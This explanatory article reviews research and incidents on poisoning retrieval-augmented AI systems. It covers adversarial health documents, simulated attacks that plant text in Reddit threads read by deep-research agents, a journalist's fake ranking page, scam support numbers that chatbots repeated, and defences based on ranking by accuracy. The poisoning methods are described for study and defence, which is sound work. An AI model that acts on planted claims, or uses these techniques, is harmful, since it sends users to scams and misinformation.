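False passages matter more when someone may act on the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) tested six language models on questions about whether a treatment works. The questions, 27 on general health and 22 on COVID-19, came from public test collections in which assessors had marked real web pages as helpful or harmful. The researchers added "adversarial" documents, which a language model had written to promote the wrong answer. In the main experiment, each model received one document at a time, and another model judged whether each response agreed with the medical consensus.

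These are GPT-5's results for neutrally worded questions:

| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| False document written from scratch | 2.6% | 31.1% |

Real misinformation nearly halved GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions, and false documents written from scratch made its answers almost always wrong. The other five models followed the same pattern, including smaller ones that anyone can download. The documents written from scratch probably did more harm because they addressed the question directly, whereas a rewritten page keeps some of the original's weaknesses.

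GPT-5 resisted false passages much better on COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against misinformation on that subject than on topics like treating warts with duct tape. The training data may also have contained more accurate text about COVID-19, and the two sets of questions used different documents, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

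The study also varied how the user worded the question. For a treatment that works, such as Dupixent for eczema, a user who leaned towards the truth might say that a doctor recommended it and ask how it works. A user who leaned the wrong way might say, "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" On general health questions with no document, GPT-5 was right 85.2% of the time when the user leaned towards the truth, 81.6% when the question was neutral and 66.7% when the user leaned the wrong way. With a harmful web page, the figures were 47.4%, 43.4% and 36.5%.

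Amirshahi and colleagues report this order as consistent across models and datasets, but there are exceptions. On COVID-19 questions with a harmful page, GPT-5 did slightly better when the user asked neutrally than when the user leaned towards the truth. Framing also mattered less when the document largely determined the answer. With a helpful page on general health, GPT-5 scored at least 96.9% regardless of framing, and with a false document written from scratch it never scored above 2.6%.

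The balance of true and false evidence affected accuracy far more than its order. In a follow-up, GPT-4.1 answered only 1.7% of general health questions correctly when given a false document written from scratch, even with users who leaned towards the truth. Adding a true document raised this to 39.1% when it came before the false one and 45.0% when it came after. With ten passages, eight of them true, GPT-4.1 often reached 100% accuracy. With eight false passages and two true ones, accuracy could fall to 4.35%.

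A reranker made that balance worse. When it chose ten passages from the whole general health collection, 94% of them were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. However, about 77% of the documents in that collection were adversarial, which is unlikely in practice.

### Facts the model already knows

Researchers studied such conflicts well before RAG products became common. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds, which are conflicts between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge, between two passages, and within the parametric knowledge itself. Early results on the first kind seemed to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages, and models followed a single one about 96%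 of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence, because the rest of a passage still fits the original name after a simple swap. Later researchers studied which facts models hold to when a passage contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts that models will be more confident about popular facts than obscure ones, and that their knowledge will be inconsistent for facts that change or are disputed.

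Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each prompt consisted of one false sentence followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even for the best-known subjects, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.7% of the time.

In some of these cases the model's own answer was already wrong, since GPT-5.5 got only 62% of the questions right without help. But even when a variant of the prompt included its earlier answer before the false sentence, the model changed its answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right.

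The model showed some resistance when it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of well-known ones. The prompt's instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt said that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence only 6–12% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

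These models can evidently resist a false statement about something they know, but by default they base their answers on the supplied text. That is fairly reasonable when a user states something and immediately asks about it, and the prompt contained no other evidence. Operators can't simply protect against false passages by telling the model to use its own knowledge instead of the document, because it would then ignore correct updates too.

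The plausibility of the false text also matters. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks meant to test its own knowledge fell from 89.2% without a conflict to 33.7% with highly plausible contradicting passages, but only to 71.8% with less plausible ones. The model apparently used its knowledge to reject claims that seemed unlikely, which offers little protection against a planted passage that changes a date by a few years.

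### Facts the model has no way to remember

Operators use RAG mostly for facts that the model's training data can't be expected to contain, such as this week's news, a local business's opening hours or a company's refund policy. A false passage about such a fact doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training.

The Harwick Bridge shows why greater intelligence alone doesn't solve this. Suppose a reader trusts a passage to be right 95% of the time and thinks that a wrong one is equally likely to name any of 50 other years. Someone who knows nothing about the bridge, and considers all 51 years equally likely, reads that it opened in 1913. They should now be 95% sure of 1913. Someone who was already 99% sure of 1931, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other years, should give 1913 a chance of only

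(0.0002 × 0.95) / (0.0002 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001 + 49 × 0.0002 × 0.001) ≈ 0.16

The first reader made no mistake in reasoning. To do better, they would need other evidence about the bridge or a reason to trust the source less.

In principle, a system that can search again can look for that evidence. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles about people, companies and events that don't exist. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. The models could search and read without limit, but in half the runs the first result of the first search was a false article written for that question. The true facts usually appeared in several independent articles, while the false claims came from one.

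| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model both with and without the false article, but its accuracy fell by more than two-thirds when the article was present. It hardly searched more in that case, averaging 6.61 searches and page reads per question instead of 6.45, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the evidence needed to reject it was available, though this comparison used a small sample from one world.

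Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top result as the most trustworthy, but they didn't test this by placing the false article lower in the results. The prompt also didn't warn the models to compare sources. Newer models, or the same ones with better instructions, may cross-check more. Even so, this experiment is the closest of these to the conditions in which people depend on retrieval, and its result is one of the worst for a frontier model.

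### Do better models make the retriever matter less?

The problem may be shrinking as models improve. PoisonedRAG reported success rates of 90% or more, but on language models that are now several generations old. In IRB, the models trained to reason before answering generally made fewer errors after a failed search than the others, and Claude Opus 4.6 retained most of its knowledge when the articles were wrong. If *a* keeps falling, a false passage in the top-k will matter less each year.

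The other reading is that, with stronger models, the remaining risk comes from retrieval. A model can reject a false passage only if its training or other evidence in the prompt contradicts it, and in most RAG systems the retriever selects that evidence. Amirshahi and colleagues draw this conclusion from the health experiments, where GPT-4.1 did very well when most passages were helpful and very badly when most were false.

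Both can be true. Suppose half of the targeted questions concern facts the model knows and half concern facts it doesn't, and r is 0.6 throughout. A new model cuts a from 0.5 to 0.1 on the known facts, but only from 0.8 to 0.7 on the unknown ones. The attack's overall success rate falls from 39% to 24%, but seven-eighths of the remaining successes are on questions the model couldn't check from memory, where the retriever matters almost as much as before.

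The measured results only partly fit this picture. They support a low value of *a* for the best models on some familiar facts, but GPT-5.5 repeated false statements about famous subjects, so a model that knows a fact may not use it. Models of similar general ability also differ too much to assume that *a* will fall as models improve in other ways. An operator would have to measure it for their own model, prompt and subject.

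## Has poisoning reached public AI search and research tools?

People are planting false text for public AI search tools to find, and the tools have repeated some of it. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens. Outsiders can't see every page that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews retrieve before answering, and an experiment that planted falsehoods on the live web would mislead people who never agreed to take part. The evidence comes from a simulation, a journalist's stunt, security firms' reports and audits of chatbot answers.

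### Why a web page is harder to plant than a passage

In most laboratory attacks, a planted passage is retrieved if it matches the question more closely than the k-th best genuine passage. Public tools usually search the web, where a page's ranking depends on much more than how well its text matches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that a search of the open web is not guaranteed to return a particular page, however relevant it is. Ranking well is hard enough to sustain a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

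A new website that gives the wrong date for the Harwick Bridge could match the question perfectly and still never rank near the top of the results. The biases that researchers measured in dense retrievers, such as a bias toward short passages, may not apply to web search either.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the ranking problem by adding text to a user-generated page that already ranks well, such as a Reddit thread. They tested this on deep-research agents, which use language models to break a question into parts, run many web searches and write a report with cited sources. They attacked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which anyone can run and modify. All three searched Google through a paid service and used GPT-4o-mini to write.

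### The same editable pages keep coming back

The researchers first ran 176 questions through each agent without altering anything. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of that content came from Reddit.

An attacker also needs a page that turns up for many questions. The study measures this by recurrence:

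ρ = (questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved the page) / (all questions on the topic)

One group of 11 questions asked whether a Roomba i3 or a Dyson V15 vacuum cleaner is better. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11, so the video's recurrence was 1. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions.

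These figures come from conditions that favour an attacker. The researchers picked topics where people rely on community advice, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing a dating app. Most questions within a topic were rewordings of one another, written by a language model. The recurrence of pages across these questions therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact words, but it is weaker evidence about questions that differ in substance. On weight-loss supplements, no agent had more than one recurring user-generated page, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the results.

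### How the simulated attack worked

To avoid posting anything online, Zhang and colleagues built a simulator called GEOSTORM that sits between the agent and the search service. The agent's query goes to Google. If the results include the target page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to the copy the agent receives. Otherwise, the agent receives unaltered results, so the attack still depends on real search rankings.

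For each topic, the researchers invented a product or service and had GPT-4o-mini write a short text promoting it. They added the text to the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in the unaltered runs. For questions about Mexican food near Austin, 12 words added to a Reddit thread recommended Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant. Co-STORM's report then listed it among real restaurants and called it "highly recommended", citing the thread.

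These are the results with one altered page per topic:

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs the page reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The first and last rows correspond to r and a in the earlier formula, and for Co-STORM 0.606 × 0.506 gives the 30.7% in the third row. The last row is the share of reports that named the invented product once the altered page had reached the agent. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. The paper's abstract rounds the last row to 38–51% but describes it as the share of generated reports that cited the planted text.

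The main experiment also relied on planted text appearing in the search engine's snippet, which an attacker can't always arrange. The agents saw only the snippet for each page, about 25 words long, and the researchers added roughly 13 words directly to it. On the real web, the search engine chooses which words from a page to show, and might not choose a new comment.

A second experiment gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically around 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. This time the researchers altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up no more than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of reports still named the invented product. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so the researchers fetched the threads from an archive, assuming that commercial companies have better crawlers.

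The attack's success varied with the invented product. When the altered page reached STORM, its reports always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never named an invented cryptocurrency. When it reached Co-STORM, the reports named the company 67% of the time and the cryptocurrency 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies, but each figure is based on a small number of questions.

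OmniThink was the hardest to fool, which the researchers credit to a step similar to the retrieval used in laboratory studies. After the web search, it splits the pages into pieces and, for each section of the report, keeps the three whose vectors match it best. This can filter out off-topic planted text, but it can't filter out a recommendation for a nonexistent restaurant if the text closely matches the section's subject.

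GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might look up Sol Azteca before recommending it. But in the invented worlds of *Synthetic Web*, GPT-5 hardly searched more when a false article topped its results.

### A supplement that doesn't exist

After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that people were already planting such text there and tightened their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much damage this could do, using 460 questions adapted from posts in communities such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. Most of the questions were about compounds with little good evidence behind them. The researchers added a comment to the search results from a supposed user who had found the compound disappointing and switched to another, which the researchers had invented.

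The altered result reached Co-STORM for 99 of the questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the invented compound. When the text reached the agent, the attack succeeded 46.5% of the time, about as often as in the main experiment (50.6%). The overall rate was lower because the page turned up less often, and Zhang and colleagues note that these questions were more diverse than the earlier ones. For an attacker who can't choose which questions people ask, 10% is probably the more realistic figure.

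The rate counts any report that mentions the compound's name, so it isn't quite a rate of bad recommendations. In the paper's example, the report says some users switched to the invented compound for better results. A reader looking for something to try might well take that as a suggestion, but it is weaker than telling them to buy the compound.

### What it costs to block or detect planted text

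The simplest defence is to keep agents away from user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues did this for Co-STORM by removing eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from its search results. This necessarily stops attacks that use those platforms. The researchers say that it also makes the reports worse, but the loss they measured is small:

| Average per question | All sources | Eight platforms removed |
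|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report | 547 words | 514 words |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so it worked from fewer sources. A language model assigned the quality score, and the researchers argue that the score mostly reflects how well the agent writes and could easily miss the loss of first-hand experience. That concern is fair for cancelling a broadband contract, where other customers may know things that the company's help page leaves out, but much less persuasive for unapproved supplements. A fixed list of eight platforms would also miss smaller forums and ordinary websites.

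Filters that look for odd-sounding text did badly. Some earlier attacks produced garbled passages, which a filter could catch by their high perplexity, but these planted snippets were slightly more predictable than normal Reddit comments. Such a filter would throw out genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Even if it flagged the more predictable text instead, the best of three such measures would pick out the planted snippet from a random pair of one planted and one genuine only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

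In a third test, the researchers compared each poisoned report with the clean report on the same question. Average similarity was 0.86–0.89, against 0.72–0.80 for clean reports on different questions within the topic. They conclude that filtering the output doesn't work. But two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. The conclusion is still believable, because one extra restaurant barely changes a 500-word report, and in practice nobody has a clean copy to compare with.

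The researchers did not measure how well a language model would detect manipulation in retrieved snippets. They calculated only how many more model calls the check would require, which was 7–11% for user-generated pages alone and 33–61% for all snippets. Checking only user-generated pages seems practical if the check works.

### What nobody could test on commercial agents

OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products run their searches on the companies' own servers, where GEOSTORM can't intercept the results. An outsider could attack them only by posting the planted text publicly and waiting for search engines to index it. Zhang and colleagues considered this unethical, so they could only examine the sources cited in the finished reports.

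On the same 176 questions, 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) were to user-generated content. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, an American broadband service, 19 times. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to user-generated content. OpenAI may filter out such pages, or its agent may read them without citing them, and the citations alone don't show which.

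Gemini's product reads pages that strangers can edit, but no one has measured how often either product would treat a stranger's additions as true. The simulation also leaves out moderators. Nobody knows how long a planted comment typically survives on Reddit, or whether it lasts long enough for a search engine to index it.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain did what the Cornell Tech researchers had ruled out by publishing a harmless lie on a personal website. The page ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and put Germain first. Germain said in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. During the interview, the host searched for the best traffic police at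 hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions, and Google's AI Overview described two officers who don't exist.

This shows that a false page can get through every stage of real commercial products, including indexing and ranking, which the simulation can't show. It doesn't show how often that happens. Germain picked a subject on which there was nothing else to find. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* observed that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

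Researchers use the term "data void" for a question that few or no reliable pages address. A planted page can rank for such a question on the open web with little difficulty, because it has hardly any competitors.

A failed attempt to imitate Germain supports this explanation. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. According to Scientific American, Germain thought this was mainly because other pages now backed up the first one, including his BBC article, which repeated the ranking to say it was false. If so, an article debunking the claim helped keep it in the answers. That would fit the laboratory findings on similarity, since a page that denies a claim shares most of its words with a page that makes it.

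Voids also form around real businesses. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website after the clothing chain Next took it over, but shoppers kept looking for it. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to clones of the shop's website that took orders and payment details but delivered nothing. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index. That fix suggests that ChatGPT found the false pages through retrieval, although Ask Silver had raised the possibility that the model itself was poisoned.

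A void can't be the full explanation, though. ChatGPT also linked to clones of Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain that still has an official website.

### Does Russia's Pravda network manipulate chatbots?

Data voids are central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers the network a deliberate effort to manipulate chatbots. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* lists this kind of "propaganda seeding" among the main ways hostile groups exploit language models.

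In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways, and about a third of the 450 responses repeated the claim. In August 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a reply, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. They concluded that the sites appear mainly in answers about claims that reliable outlets haven't covered.

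The gap between a third and 5% may partly reflect the two audits' different prompts. NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests to write something that presented the claim as true. In the health experiments with GPT-5, a user's framing could change the answer even when no document was involved. A chatbot that repeats a claim may also have gotten it from somewhere other than the Pravda sites.

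The two audits are most closely comparable on the share of responses that pointed to the network itself. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 responses (12%) linked to one of the network's articles. The later audit's figure was 8%, so the gap between the audits is much smaller on this measure.

The two explanations can both be true. Someone who publishes huge numbers of pages about claims that no reliable outlet has covered is filling data voids, possibly on purpose. It is still disputed whether these pages also change the answers to ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine, which plenty of reliable pages cover. An audit can count bad answers, but it can't show how the chatbot would have answered without the network's pages in its search results. Removing those pages from the results, much as GEOSTORM adds text, would test that directly.

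If the problem is mostly voids, chatbots could decline to answer when they find only obscure sources, and fact-checkers could publish material for them to find. If the volume of pages is shifting answers more widely, blocking the network matters more. Both audits date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the chatbots the audits tested, so neither measures the current rate.

### False support numbers

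Scammers can succeed even where accurate information is available if they can make the same false claim appear in many places. In September 2026, the security firm Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which scammers publish false customer-service numbers, email addresses and login pages for well-known companies. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the firm had found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, all of which publish genuine contact details.

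The scammers put the same number on forums, review sites and social networks, and in posts on university and government websites. They write it with emojis and special characters, which helps it get past filters but doesn't stop a language model from reading it. Copies in web archives can remain after a site deletes the original. This case is harder than the single false article in *Synthetic Web*, because a model that checks a number against other pages may find the scammers' number again.

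The researchers called some of the numbers. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. Globes describes call centres that provide the service but charge far more than the official price.

This is better evidence of harm than a stunt, because real criminals are running the scheme and real people answer the phones, but it is poor evidence of how often such poisoning happens. The figure of 374 is the number of brands whose names the scammers used, not the number of wrong chatbot answers, and IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that it is the firm's own count, not an independent one. Kurir reports tens of thousands of planted pages but an unknown number of victims.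 The firm sells protection, so it has a reason to publicise the threat, but an earlier report by another security company, Aurascape, which Gizmodo covered, also described scam numbers appearing in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

The security firm Podqi checked 6,795 chatbot answers for links to fake shops. The headline result in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) is that the AI advised buying in 57% of the dangerous answers. That percentage covers only answers that were already unsafe, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all shopping answers lead to a fake shop.

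Neither Google nor OpenAI accepted the Dark Sourcery findings as a security flaw when the researchers reported them. According to Globes, Google classed misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's responses vary. That variation is a reason to repeat the same question many times and report how often the false phone number appears, but the number is still a problem for anyone who rings it.

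### Google's rules against manipulation

Google has treated planted web pages mainly as spam. In March 2025, its policy defined spam as content meant to deceive users or manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". Since 15 May 2026, three months after the hot-dog test, the definition has also covered "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

The change added no new rules. Its purpose was to clarify that the existing policies apply to all of Search, according to Google's changelog, quoted in PPC Land (2026). A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company had long applied its spam protections to AI features, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*. Dnes.bg also reported that people were still using exactly the same tricks.

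Google appears to be enforcing the policy more often. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, reports that Google attributed the large number of spam updates that year to there being far more new content than before. Google also said it was using AI to catch more of the spam.

A spam policy suits cases like Germain's, where someone builds a page to deceive and Google can lower its ranking. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, argues from the Cornell Tech results that such a policy is poorly suited to the simulated attack on deep-research agents. That attack plants one comment in a genuine Reddit thread that ranks well because people find it useful, so demoting the thread would penalize everyone else who wrote in it. The policy also depends on intent, so it doesn't cover a page that is merely mistaken or out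 of date.

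## Can ranking take account of accuracy and source reliability?

Google's spam policy depends on why someone published a page. A ranking system with some estimate of a page's accuracy could instead rank false pages lower whatever their authors' motives. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu et al.) found that relevance scores are a poor substitute for such an estimate. Researchers have tried checking what pages claim, training rankers on fact-checkers' evidence, and rating sources.

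### Search tests that penalise wrong answers

Most search benchmarks can't show whether a ranking favours true pages. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that the labels in MS MARCO cover only whether a passage is on topic. One exception is a series of health-search tests that ran from 2019 to 2022 at TREC, a search evaluation programme run by NIST. Amirshahi and colleagues took the helpful and harmful web pages for their GPT-5 experiments from the 2020 and 2021 rounds.

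*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a search task in which every question was about whether a treatment works, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers settled each answer in advance from a credible medical source (in this case, no). Teams searched more than a billion web pages, and assessors graded the results for usefulness, for whether they supported the treatment, and for credibility.

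The organisers combined these grades into a scale from −3 to 12. A very useful, correct page of excellent credibility gets 12, and a page that isn't useful gets 0. A wrong page gets −1 if it has low credibility and −3 if it has excellent credibility, presumably because more readers would believe it. Each system received one score for how closely its ranking matched an ideal ranking of the helpful pages, where higher is better, and another for how closely it matched a ranking of the harmful pages, where lower is better.

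| System | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with a short query | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Keyword search with the full question | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| The same, followed by a medical relevance reranker | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Separate models for usefulness, stance and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Keyword search within a curated collection | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Reranking by agreement with the official answer | 0.298 | 0.040 |

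Keyword search with a short query matched the harmful ranking better than the helpful one. The relevance reranker did more good than harm: compared with keyword search on the same wording, it raised the helpful score by 0.065 and the harmful score by 0.030. These results cover only 32 questions, because the assessors ran out of time and some questions had no harmful pages.

The system in the last row did far better because its designers rewrote each question to match the official verdict, then favoured pages that agreed with it. The rules allowed this only in a separate "manual" category.

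In 2022, Pradeep and Lin replaced the official answer with a prediction from a GPT model, which they improved using the 2021 questions and answers. The predictions were right for 86% of the questions. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and colleagues report that the best automatic system had a helpful score of 0.350 and a harmful score of 0.089, compared with 0.199 and 0.149 for keyword search.

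The same team also submitted runs labelled "neg", apparently with every predicted answer reversed, since the matching predictions were 14% accurate instead of 86%. In one system, this lowered the helpful score from 0.341 to 0.148 and raised the harmful score from 0.117 to 0.287. The ranking was then worse than keyword search on both measures.

This requirement is awkward for RAG because a model that can already predict the answer has less need for retrieved passages. The passages may still add detail and give the user something to check, but the method can't help with facts the model never learned.

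### Checking web pages against scientific papers

A ranking system can also get its answer from a trusted collection instead of from a model's memory. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, did this with PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. Their system finds ten sentences in the archive that match the user's question and has a language model summarise them in 64 words, with references. It then compares each web page d with that summary G:

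F(d,G) = 0.65 × stance(d,G) + 0.35 × cos(d,G)

The stance score measures how much the page supports the summary, and the cosine measures how similar the two texts are. The final ranking weights F at 0.55 and the page's keyword score at 0.45. Upadhyay and Viviani chose these weights using five questions from each dataset and left those questions out of the test.

They scored the top ten results on the 2020 TREC collection with a measure that combines relevance and credibility. Keyword search scored 0.205, the best earlier method 0.246 and their system 0.272. But they used only the labels for usefulness and credibility, and left out the label for the answer each page gives. A wrong page from a credible-looking source could therefore improve a system's score, although the 2021 organisers ranked such pages as the most harmful.

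Upadhyay and Viviani themselves call the accuracy score an approximation, and its cosine part can't reliably separate a claim from its denial.

Their own example shows how the summary can go wrong. For the question of whether 5G antennas cause COVID-19, one retrieved sentence came from a survey about reasons for refusing vaccination and reported "no statistically significant difference" in people's average answers. The summary cites that paper for the claim that no statistically significant evidence links 5G to the pandemic. The conclusion is correct, but the cited sentence doesn't support it. On a less familiar question, a similar misreading could produce a false standard for judging every other page.

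An operator who trusts PubMed Central enough to check web pages against it could have the model answer from PubMed Central directly. Checking pages this way makes more sense for a search engine whose users want readable web pages than for a RAG system that only needs an answer.

### Finding evidence for and against a claim

Fact-checking systems have a related problem, because a page can be about a claim without helping to check it. *+VeriRel* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 patients frequently use ibuprofen for headaches. A statement that ibuprofen can treat headaches is relevant, but it isn't evidence about COVID-19 patients. A statement that paracetamol is the most common medicine for any COVID-19 symptom does count as evidence.

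Deng and colleagues use a verifier, a model that reads a claim c and a document d and estimates the chances that the document supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information. The document's evidence score is

s(c,d) = P(support) + P(refute)

Some researchers average a verifier's score for each document with an ordinary relevance score. Running the verifier on every document would be too slow for a large system, so they train a smaller reranker to predict the combined score directly.

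The formula gives a high score to passages that either support or refute a claim. Suppose the claim is that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. The verifier might give the true passage a 0.95 chance of supporting the claim and a 0.01 chance of refuting it, and the reverse for the false passage that says 1913. Both passages would then score 0.96. This suits a fact-checker, who needs evidence on both sides before reaching a verdict, but it doesn't help a RAG system choose the true date.

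On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, +VeriRel ranked 62.2% of the relevant documents first, compared with 55.0% for the leading reranker, monoT5-3B. A version trained without the verifier's scores reached 57.9%, so the scores account for more than half of the gain. On claims about COVID-19, +VeriRel ranked fewer of the relevant documents first than monoT5-3B did (55.6% against 58.3%) but more in the top three (80.4% against 74.9%). Deng and colleagues say incomplete labels lower the first-place figures, because each claim has evidence marked in only one document.

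Better retrieval improved the final verdicts, but by very different amounts in two evaluations. When the fact-checker read the top three documents, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken findings, rose from 65.6 to 70.0 on a reconstructed SciFact test set. On the official leaderboard, it rose only from 72.25 to 72.47.

*Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (Sriram, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier retriever trained to find indirect evidence. In the paper's example, a claim concerns whether the antibody treatment REGN-COV2 contains fetal tissue, and a useful page might mention only that the treatment's developers used mice. The retriever, called the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker, is a version of Contriever trained on such cases. Its training signals were GPT-4's labels for which passages would help answer a question about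 a claim, and whether a passage led GPT-4 to the known answer.

On 200 examples, the new retriever raised the accuracy of the final verdicts from 54% to 60%. Contriever trained on ordinary MS MARCO questions reached 59%, so the special training beat standard training by only about two examples.

The second signal comes close to rewarding truth, because a passage that leads to the wrong answer can become a negative example. However, a passage can also become a negative because it gives no answer or a different but valid one. Sriram and colleagues found that many negatives chosen with this signal were relevant, so they took the final model's negatives from passages that GPT-4 had labelled irrelevant. This removed the part of the training most likely to penalise falsehood.

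### Training with false near-copies

A more direct method would train the retriever with true passages as matches and false near-copies as negatives. The training loss already allows this, as the Harwick Bridge calculation showed, but little published work does it for factual accuracy. Most research on negatives, such as *ARHN* (2026), still focuses on correcting relevance labels.

*Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) comes closer. It used GPT-5 to write negatives that keep the question's topic and vocabulary but are "semantically irrelevant or contradictory". The contradictory negatives could train a retriever to detect a changed fact, but the irrelevant ones train ordinary relevance, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to factual training.

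Adeola's training in *Focus On Facts* dealt more specifically with changed facts, but the model always had the original text to compare against. A user's question about the Harwick Bridge doesn't include the correct date.

This limits what a retriever can learn from factual negatives. Training can push the Harwick passage with the wrong date away from the question, but that doesn't give the retriever the opening date of any other bridge. The retriever may learn more facts, or learn to represent dates and names more precisely. Both would be useful, but neither would let it detect a false date for a bridge it has never encountered.

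If people wrote all the true training passages and a language model wrote all the false ones, the retriever could lower its loss just by detecting machine-written style. It would then rank accurate machine-written passages too low and fail to demote falsehoods written by people. Adding machine-written versions of the true passages would remove this shortcut.

### Rating the source

A system that can't judge a statement may still have useful information about where it came from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the question by a reliability rating for its type of source:

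score(q,d) = sim(q,d) × λ(source of d)

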